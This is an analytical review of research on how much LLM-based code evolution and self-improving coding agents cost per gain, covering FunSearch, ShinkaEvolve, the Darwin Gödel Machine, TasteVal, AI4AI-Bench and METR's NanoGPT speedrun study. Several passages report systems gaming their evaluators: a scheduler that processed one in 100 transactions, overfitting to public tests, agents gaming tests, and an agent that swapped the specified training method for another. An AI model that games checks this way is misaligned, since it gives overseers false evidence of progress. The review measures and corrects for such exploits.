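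### From FunSearch to ShinkaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolves one function inside a larger program:

1. A person writes the evaluator and the fixed part of the program.
2. The loop picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code, and shows them to the language model.
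3. The model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it, and the loop stores it if the output is valid.
5. Several populations evolve separately. Every four hours the loop deletes the worse half of them and restarts each from a top program in a surviving population.

FunSearch's main result was a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. The results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, but only 4 of 140 experiments reached 512 points. If each experiment used about a million samples, each success took about 35 million on average.

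On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in its solution and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a further gain more than four times as large as the first.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor, can evolve code in any programming language, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It has the same two main parts: a language model that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The total cost of its results is not public, but Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) call its budget "likely much higher" than the $20 per problem they spent in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Sample counts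 also omit human labour. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The Japanese company Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer trials. It rejects near-copies of earlier programs before testing them and sends more requests to whichever language models have produced the largest improvements. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested it on a problem from AlphaEvolve's list, which is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63598 in 150 trials, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of that run at about $12.

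The low count is partly due to hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt stated the best known result, 2.635, and suggested where to place large and small circles. All three of Gideoni's repeat runs with this prompt matched the published result, but only one of three did with a prompt that left out most of the hints. Three runs per prompt are too few for a precise estimate, but if these rates are typical, the hints reduced the average number of runs per success from three to one.

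### How 121 runs spent their iterations

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs cover four evolution systems, five language models and 16 tasks, of which six are from mathematics and ten from programming contests.

The mathematics runs reached their best score after a median of 75 per cent of the budget, and the contest runs after 49 per cent. Independent draws would give a median of 50 per cent, since each draw is equally likely to be the best. By this measure, the contest runs showed no sign of building on earlier gains, while the mathematics runs kept improving for longer. The starting programs may explain some of the difference. Contest runs began with large programs whose length hardly changed, whereas the mathematics programs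 typically grew by a third.

Most iterations contributed nothing to the final program, which typically descended from a line of six earlier programs in mathematics and four in the contests.

The loops also spent part of their budget re-adding lines they had already deleted. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is unavoidable, because the stock of deleted lines only grows, and restoring a line can be the right way to undo a bad edit.

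The most helpful kinds of edit were rare. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. The odds ratio compares the odds that an edit of a given type raises the score with the odds for other edits.

| Type of edit | Edits of this type | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an outside software library | 104 | 3.58 |
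| Makes the program more efficient | 464 | 1.61 |
| Changes the program's overall design | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The dataset contains more than 10,000 edits, so only about one in a hundred used a new library. This category is the least certain, because it was the only one where the language model's labels did not agree well with a human's.

Conventional tuning could have produced much of the progress late in runs on mathematics problems. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model identify the adjustable numbers in each, and gave a statistical tuner 24 evaluator calls to improve them. Tuning raised the scores of 22 programs. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score from the full run, and 13 matched or beat it. One run was on Heilbronn's problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three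 of them is as large as possible. Evolution ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

Late improvements in these runs were therefore expensive partly because a language model was doing work that a simpler tool does well. The tuner still needed a program with a good structure, which evolution had supplied.

Some of the contest gains disappeared on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, raising their scores on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points. The cost per change that held up on the hidden tests was therefore higher than one would estimate from the public best-so-far curves.

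### Longer runs or more runs?

A budget of 800 trials allows four runs of 200 iterations or 40 runs of 20. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) compared such splits using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in three evolution systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each system made 40 independent runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks.

The paper lists the best way to divide about 800 trials into runs for three tasks from computer systems research, and the best split varied. In six of the nine combinations of system and task, four to seven runs of more than 110 iterations worked best, so building on earlier gains usually helped more than starting over. But on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model requests, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations, while EvoX did best with four runs of 196.

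Oved and colleagues also conclude that long runs often waste trials. Their clearest example is AdaEvolve's run on a task of scheduling database transactions to finish quickly, where the score peaked after 40 iterations. However, the winning program scheduled only one of every 100 transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. It scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. As with the GPU kernels that skipped work, no valid program could beat that score, so the early plateau doesn't show how quickly real improvements ran out.

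The best system on Heilbronn's problem depended on the number of runs. AdaEvolve led when each system had one run, but EvoX led when each had 40. A comparison based on single runs can therefore favour a system that falls behind when each has more runs.

Separate runs are independent draws, so the 1/n rule applies to them. After 40 runs, there is an even chance that the next improvement takes at least 40 more runs (8,000 trials).

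### Counting tokens instead of trials

In code evolution, as in genetic programming, later trials take more compute than earlier ones. This is because the prompt contains the current program and examples of earlier ones, and both grow during a run. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs, each from the task description alone, and the best one is kept, so the prompt does not grow.

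Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared the token use of evolutionary search and independent sampling in 600 runs. An evolution trial used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, about a sixth as many on average. Earlier comparisons with equal numbers of trials had therefore given evolution about six times as many tokens.

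Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling using equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator. Evolution scored at most 5 per cent higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on Heilbronn's problem, it scored 23 to 28 per cent higher. The team describes evolution's advantage as often an accounting artefact.

In the team's own results, removing the exploits appears to have reduced evolution's lead over sampling more than counting tokens did. The largest reported lead, a score five times as high as sampling's, came from the transaction-scheduling exploit and fell to 2 per cent once the team excluded it. Without the exploits, evolution's average lead was 8.5 per cent at equal numbers of trials and 6.9 per cent, about a fifth smaller, at equal tokens.

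Giving sampling six times as many attempts made little difference because its curve had already flattened:

| Task | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.00% |
| PRISM | 0.38% |
| Transaction scheduling | 0.44% |
| Heilbronn's problem | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 3.63% |

Because returns are this flat, matching even a small lead in score can take many more tokens. On transaction scheduling, evolution led by 2 to 4 per cent. If each doubling of samples kept adding 0.44 per cent, sampling would need about 23 times as many tokens to close a gap of 2 per cent. On Heilbronn's problem, closing a gap of 23 per cent would take around 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many tokens. The headline result is that the two methods score about the same when they use equal numbers of tokens. These estimates extrapolate from a single doubling,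 but they point the other way, because sampling could need far more tokens to reach the same score.

Oved and colleagues also capped the comparison at the number of tokens their pool of samples could cover, about a fifth of those used in the evolution runs. Evolution's curves were still rising at that point, so its lead would probably have grown in a longer comparison.

### Where evolution keeps gaining

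Evolution's lead on the same task can vary greatly with the language model. With Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, evolution again had a small lead on circle packing and a lead of 17 to 26 per cent on Heilbronn's problem. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30 per cent on the three computer systems tasks at equal token use. On Cloudcast, it led by 53 to 59 per cent with Gemini but was nearly level when the model was GPT-5-mini.

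*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) also found lasting gains, in programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity between services as signal quality changes. It compared evolving programs with prompting for each one independently, and gave each method ten runs of 64 trials. Independent prompting improved little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving. On new data, prompting averaged 16 and evolution 32, on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple threshold rule and 100 is that of a policy with perfect knowledge of the signal. The budgets were matched by trials, not tokens, so evolution probably cost more.

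The same study started evolution from programs of different quality, so it gives unusually direct evidence of how much effort each further improvement takes. The table shows average results on the search data.

| Starting program | Score before | Score after 64 trials | Trials per 0.1 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.564 | 18 |
| Program from prompting | 0.297 | 0.394 | 66 |
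| Expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.617 | 84 |
| Best program from earlier evolution | 0.678 | 0.681 | about 2,000 |

The same 64 trials raised the score less when it started higher. The last row fits the apple-picking model, in which an agent that follows another with the same abilities finds little left to improve. But the starting score can't be the only cause, because the greedy rule started below the program from prompting and ended well above it. The greedy rule was also much shorter, at 40 lines compared with 134.

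An easy improvement remained after evolution had stalled. The researchers read one evolved program and found that it overestimated the best possible data rate fivefold. Correcting one number raised its score from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than the average result of the searches that had started from the best program. As in EvoTrace, the loop had produced a useful structure with a badly chosen number.

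### Simple baselines and the choice of problem

Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the machinery of these systems contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two baselines. One sampled programs independently. The other generated a batch of programs, showed the language model a random selection of those that ran, and asked for another batch. Neither deliberately favoured the better programs. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and independent sampling did so on four. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, so luck could have changed some of those results.

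A cheap search doesn't always catch up, though. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the three methods with $20 budgets got past 438. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports that its own system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets, so the search method can affect the results.

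Restating the problem sometimes helped more than any search method. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems, lower values are better. AlphaEvolve and the three $20 methods all improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, which was as far as the problem's formulation allowed. People had to change the formulation to get further. Gideoni's team rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions that were easier to optimise, and all three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This gain was about 20 times as large as the one from the original search.

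Noisy tests add another cost. Gideoni and colleagues evolved programs that call a language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. Testing one program typically costs $1 to $10. The programs that each search selected lost more than 10 per cent in accuracy on a new test, compared with about 5 per cent for a majority vote over repeated answers. Reducing the random error to half a percentage point would require more than 20 times as many test runs as usual. Testing every program briefly and repeating the test only for the best fifth costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly.

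### Conventional tuners on autoresearch

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. Conventional tuners could adjust 14 settings, while some of the language-model agents could edit the whole training script. All methods started from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better.

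| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9910 |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a conventional tuner | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 |
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The smallest model gained nothing by editing code, while larger models gained much more. But Opus 4.6 only matched TPE, as the difference between them was a tenth of the variation between repeated runs. TPE also needed no language model, and the 24-hour limit excluded the time language models spent writing proposals.

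Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES, a conventional tuner, proposes settings and learns from every result. On 30 per cent of trials, a language model is given CMA-ES's current estimates and can replace the proposed settings. With Opus 4.6, Centaur produced the largest improvement of any method, about a fifth more than TPE's.

Ferreira and colleagues state that no meaningful improvement occurred after 300 trials. This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it sounds, because a full trial takes five minutes and only 288 fit in 24 hours. Runs got well past 300 mainly when many trials crashed early. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a second day of working trials would have gained.

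### Making each trial cheaper

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of proposals by asking for several programs in each request, which spreads the cost of the shared prompt across them. It asks for more programs per request when a population stops improving and fewer when it is improving steadily. With the same number of tested programs, TurboEvolve used 73 per cent fewer requests than OpenEvolve and cost 71 per cent less on average, and it scored better in 13 of 16 comparisons. On circle packing with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cost of 800 programs fell from $22.51 to $1.12. These costs exclude the computation for running the tests.

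The extra programs in each request also had diminishing returns. In a test with seven programs per request, the first program improved on its parent 9 per cent of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 33 per cent of the time. If each program had an independent 9 per cent chance of improving on its parent, at least one would have done so about 49 per cent of the time.

If each program takes 71 per cent less to produce, the same budget covers about 3.5 times as many programs. If each improvement takes twice as many programs as the last, that increase is used up before the number needed has doubled twice.

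### The shape of the curves

Within a run, the best score rises in jumps separated by flat stretches. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues saw fast early gains, then slower ones, then small refinements. In Yang's tests, TurboEvolve needed an average of 107 programs to reach a score of 2.63 and 212 to reach 2.635. It typically passed 2.6359 in the same jump, and the remaining 588 programs added less than 0.0001. Several very different systems have stopped at about 2.6360, so this is probably close to the highest possible score. Circle packing is therefore a poor test of whether code evolution can keep making progress.

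How sharply the curves flatten depends mainly on the task. The table shows how much the best score rose in the September study by Oved and colleagues when a system had 40 runs instead of one, and so 40 times as many trials. It omits Cloudcast and two transaction-scheduling results because flawed tests had inflated some of the winning scores.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
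| PRISM | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Circle packing | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Transaction scheduling | – | 3.1% | – |
| Heilbronn's problem | 16% | 19% | 15% |

Even on Heilbronn's problem, which showed the highest returns of these, each doubling of the budget raised the score by only about 3 per cent on average. If that rate continued, every further 3 per cent would cost as much as all the previous spending. On PRISM, most of the extra money produced almost no improvement.

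A better language model or a more efficient way of generating programs can raise the whole curve, as Opus 4.6 and TurboEvolve did. Counting tokens instead of trials makes the late part of a curve flatter, because later prompts are longer, and removing exploits can eliminate the curve's largest jumps. None of these corrections straightens a flattening curve. Easy gains returned only when someone changed the search itself, by restricting it to symmetric solutions, rewriting the problem or using a conventional tuner to set the numbers.

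## Can a better improver offset the rising cost?

Most of the loops kept the same proposer throughout. To improve it, either the loop can rewrite its own agent code around an unchanged language model, or people can replace the model with a newer one. So far, the gains from rewriting agent code have levelled off. Newer models have raised efficiency much more, though no loop's budget includes the cost of developing them.

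### Agents that rewrite their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The evaluator runs the newest version on coding benchmarks and records its scores, cost and speed.
2. The loop picks the best version so far. Scores make up half of the rating, cost a quarter and speed a quarter.
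3. That version studies the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version.

Fifteen iterations cost about $7,000. The agent's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 per cent, and four of the 15 new versions scored higher than every earlier version. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that every iteration cost the same.

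| Version that set a new best | Success rate | Iterations since the last best | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 3 | $280 |
| 4 | 38% | 1 | $29 |
| 9 | 47% | 5 | $260 |
| 14 | 53% | 5 | $390 |

The first four iterations cost about $90 per point gained, and the other eleven about $340. But with only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 7 points, so the last gain may not be real. Averages over several versions are more reliable, and they kept rising, but by less each time: 18 per cent for the starting agent and its first three successors, 33 per cent for the next five versions and 45 per cent for the last seven.

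A second experiment used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the agent hardly improved. One of its sub-agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, which alone scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests. The whole agent started at an average of 76 per cent. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps the agent later added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

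Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a longer search from a simpler agent. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change on coding tasks instead. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. Any of them can become the parent of a new version, but those with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be chosen.

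A run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The team also tested restricted versions of the system:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
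| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every new version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the starting agent kept as the improver throughout, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench, mostly in the early iterations. Letting the improver change as well added another 11 points. The archive mattered about as much. On the path to the best agent, the score twice fell below the parent's, and a greedy loop would have discarded both versions. The team reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences on SWE-bench are less certain.

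### The limits set by the fixed parts

Neither system could change its language model, its test tasks or the rule for choosing parents. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and finished at 50 per cent or slightly above, though on different sets of tasks. This suggests that the model limited what better agent code could achieve.

A test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this. With the newer model, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, but the starting agent solved only 19 per cent, no more than before. The new model therefore helped only with the better code. On Polyglot, switching from the starting agent to the evolved one added just over one point with either of two other models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but such a small gain suggests that much of the code had compensated for the weaknesses of one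 model.

### Does a better agent produce better successors?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. One statistic supports this. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote them all, so the number of attempts per working version fell from 3.1 to 1.9. This saving has a limit, because even a perfect improver needs one attempt per version. Self-modification alone wasn't enough to produce it, since the rate was also 32.5 per cent in the system without an archive.

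In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly. Their system separates the task agent, which does the work, from the meta agent, which rewrites both. The team evolved the two on paper reviewing and robot training, then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They chose which agents to move by how much the agents' descendants had improved, giving less weight to gains that came many steps later. They then froze the meta agent and had it produce 50 new task agents.

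| Moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.00 |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.10 |
| Evolved meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had acquired a memory and a way of tracking results across versions. Skill at the old tasks contributed little, though the estimate of 0.10 is very uncertain (range 0 to 0.56). Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, moved in the same way, had a median gain of zero. So a better task agent is not reliably a better improver outside coding.

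The gain of 0.63 also overstates the difference in skill. The task agents started at zero because they gave answers in the wrong format, so the test partly measured whether the meta agent could fix the format.

The advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of a longer run. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could also change, the system that began with evolved agents scored 0.64 and the one that began from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The better improver had mainly reached the plateau sooner. In a run that started from a strong human-designed grader, 200 iterations raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.70, or about 67 iterations per percentage point. The evolved agents needed less than one iteration per point when they started from zero.

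*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that gains from AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent, transferred more widely. Its strongest agent matched or beat a leading human-designed one on four benchmarks that the loop had not used, including one on weather forecasting. On another set of tasks, the rate at which its agents gamed the test fell from 55 to 32 per cent during the run, compared with 39 per cent for the human-designed agent. Fewer false gains mean a lower cost per real gain, but neither result shows that the agent found its own next improvement at lower cost.

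### Cheaper tests of new versions

Testing accounts for much of the cost of self-improvement. In the run by Robeyns and colleagues, testing one version on one benchmark problem cost about $2. Testing 16 versions on the 100 problems from the two public benchmarks would therefore have cost about $3,200, nearly half the total budget.

*Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, reduces this cost by having a language model judge the proposed changes, so that only the most promising are tested on the benchmark. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the method raised the success rate on part of SWE-bench Verified by more than 11 per cent for $25, in fewer than three steps. If that means 11 percentage points, each point cost about $2, compared with $90 in the first four iterations of the $7,000 run. However, the two runs used different models and starting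 agents, and such a short run can't show how the cost changes later. A judge that ranks changes badly could also pick the wrong ones, as weight sharing often did in architecture search.

### What new model generations add

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently different language models use experiments. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This separates research judgement from programming skill. The eight tasks are AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and each run gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

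Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task. If a model needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost an average of $282, including computing and the coding agent. An expert's run cost $9,123 on the same basis, including salary.

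Newer models also kept improving their solutions for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43 per cent of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 found a better solution, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5. These late gains are consistent with the jump that the apple-picking model predicts for each model generation, but they could also occur because newer models make better use of their record of experiments.

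More thinking by the same model had a smaller effect. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, about as much as 1.4 months of the recent trend, though the confidence interval includes zero. Its total cost rose by 53 per cent, so the extra reasoning would save money only where GPU time is scarcer than its price reflects.

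The tasks are also easier to score than much real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, but four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, whereas in the best human runs, people first measured how much results varied between repeats and ignored gains smaller than that.

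TasteVal also leaves out the choice of research problem, which is harder to score. TASTE is a set of 92 comparisons between pairs of AI safety proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with its preferred answer only 77 per cent of the time. A loop meant to improve the choice of problems would have a much noisier evaluator than a loop that measures a model's error.

### More spending or different changes?

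*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests whether agents can improve the methods used to train AI models. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training code in a research project. The evaluator then runs that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with a test that the agent can't run. A score of 0.1 matches the original code, and 1 is the best possible result.

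The average score was 0.166 across ten projects and 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort. More than 40% of attempts scored below 0.1, so they made the project worse or produced no usable model. For OpenAI's models, the table shows the lowest and highest effort settings. The costs cover the agent's work on all ten projects but not the final training runs.

| Model | Cost at lowest effort | Cost at highest effort | Score at lowest effort | Score at highest effort |
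|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $339 | $626 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $4 | $346 | 0.065 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $17 | $108 | 0.091 | 0.139 |

Chi and colleagues report that the median cost rose about twentyfold while the average score roughly doubled. But total spending on the three models only tripled, because Sol was already expensive at the lowest setting. Terra's $4 run produced nothing usable on four of the ten projects.

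One project accounts for about half of the rise in scores. It originally used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles, but some agents got perfect scores by training the model to imitate optimal moves instead. Without that project, the average for OpenAI's models rises from 0.097 to 0.153.

The choice of model could matter more than the amount spent. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort scored 0.288 for $166, while Sol at its highest setting scored 0.245 for nearly four times as much. The two used different agent software, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model.

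Results also differed by the kind of change. Just over half of the submissions altered only how training ran, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved model to keep, and these averaged 0.126. Submissions that changed how the model learned, such as the loss function or the source of feedback, averaged 0.226. Without the reinforcement learning project, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger models changed how the model learned more often, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves contributed.

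At the lowest effort setting, 8 per cent of submissions changed how the model learned, compared with 64 per cent at the highest. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents attempt these changes. Their averages only partly support this. Multiplying the rise of 56 percentage points by the 0.100 score gap associated with these changes gives 0.056, just over half of the total increase in score. Part of the rest comes from more agents finishing the job, since most attempts that produced no usable model were at the two lowest settings.

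### Comparing the two rates

Within a single run, costs rise much faster than models improve. In SkyPilot's eight-hour session, the cost of lowering the score by 0.001 rose about 14-fold over the first four phases. If efficiency doubles every three months, new models would take about 11 months to offset that increase, or between 6 and 19 months given the uncertainty in the trend. At the pace before December 2025, it would have taken more than four years.

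Over several model generations, the comparison is more favourable. On Heilbronn's problem, doubling the budget raised the best score by about 3 per cent. If the TasteVal trend applied there, a team with a constant budget could expect to gain about 3 per cent every three months. The same team would gain almost nothing on the scheduling task PRISM, where even 40 times as many trials added at most 2 per cent.

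Flat curves also make the multiplier look large. If doubling the computation adds only 3 per cent to a score, a model that scores 3 per cent higher counts as twice as efficient. The final scores in TasteVal have doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than the multiplier, with no clear acceleration. Over 14.6 months, the recent efficiency trend would amount to a 29-fold increase, so doubling the score would require about 29 times as much effective computation. This figure is rough because the score trend goes back to 2023 and the uncertainty in the efficiency trend alone allows anything from 8-fold to several hundredfold.

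Better models have therefore more than offset the rising cost on these tasks, in that the same 40 GPU-hours now produce a better result. But every model in TasteVal starts each task from the beginning. In a continuing loop, a new model has to improve on its predecessor's best solution, which already includes the easy gains.

The type of improvement may also limit how long the trend lasts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by novelty. Most tuned or combined known methods, a few modified a known method, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so beating them on these tasks did not require a new component. If further gains require new ideas, efficiency may stop doubling at the recent pace.

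## What does one more per cent cost people and AI agents on the same problem?

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison between people and AI agents, because people had worked on it for almost two years before METR gave it to agents. It is a public contest, separate from Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard, to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on web text kept out of training. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the GPU code and most other parts of the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 81 seconds.

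METR's July 2026 study introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human would each achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money on smaller budgets, and the human does on larger ones. Finding the horizon requires plotting improvement against spending for both people and the agent.

### What people spent

METR interviewed two contributors who together set 25 of the 82 records, and asked how long six of those records took. The costs below use METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

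| Record | Cut in training time | Hours of work | Labour cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | $5,400 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | $8,000 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | $600 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | $3,000 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | $1,800 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | $1,400 |

Together the six records took 142 hours and cut the record time by 9.8 per cent, so each 1 per cent took about 14 hours. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. The inventor of record 58, a new form of attention, tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. The contributors spent little on computing, about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and METR left that spending out.

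For the other records, METR had a language model, Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each one and estimate the hours a skilled engineer would have needed. On the six records above, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. That raised the average since early 2025 from 10 to 16 hours per 1 per cent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both approaches gave roughly 16 hours, but METR had fitted one to the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The uncertainty in the correction alone means the average could be anywhere from about 11 to 26 hours.

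By these estimates, the 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. The cost of a further 1 per cent rose sharply around record 19, in January 2025:

| Records | Training time | Labour | Successive 1% cuts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 45 minutes to 189 seconds | $50,000 | 265 | about $200 |
| 20–82 | 189 to 81 seconds | $200,000 | 84 | about $2,400 |

METR rounds the second figure to $2,500 and uses it as the human price of 1 per cent.

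### Why the cost jumped

Most of the first 20 records used existing ideas from elsewhere. Record 12, for example, used FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for attention, and gained about 30 per cent in speed. METR counts only one of the 20 as an invention, the optimizer Muon. AI companies have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2. After January 2025, when contestants had largely caught up with published research, a third of the records were inventions.

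By the language model's estimates, an idea imported from other researchers took about 2 hours of work per 1 per cent, and an invented one about eight times as much. But METR's figures exclude what those researchers spent developing the imported ideas. The true cost of the early gains was therefore well above $200 per 1 per cent, and the twelvefold jump is partly due to this omission. A loop that starts with a language model trained on a wide range of existing work will probably show the same pattern, with low costs until it has used up the ideas the model learned in training.

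### Why it then stayed flat

From early 2025, the training time fell by more than half, with no visible rise in the hours people needed for each 1 per cent improvement. This surprised METR, which had expected the hours to rise as the program improved and doubts that they would stay level over a wider range. The hours per 1 per cent depend on how much each record gains and how long it takes to achieve, and the evidence for the gains is much better than the evidence for the time taken.

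*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025 with its time. Contestants took 29 records to cut the time from 180.8 to 127.7 seconds, 21 more to reach 91.0 and another 20 to reach 67.6. Each record cut the time by an average of 1.2 per cent in the first period, 1.6 per cent in the second and 1.5 per cent in the third, so there is no sign that gains were shrinking.

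The hours are far less certain, because the language model that estimated them was given the finished code and the discussion around it, but few of the failed attempts. If good ideas became harder to find, most of the extra effort would go into failed attempts, so the estimates could stay flat even if the real effort had risen. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. METR itself calls the conclusion very weak.

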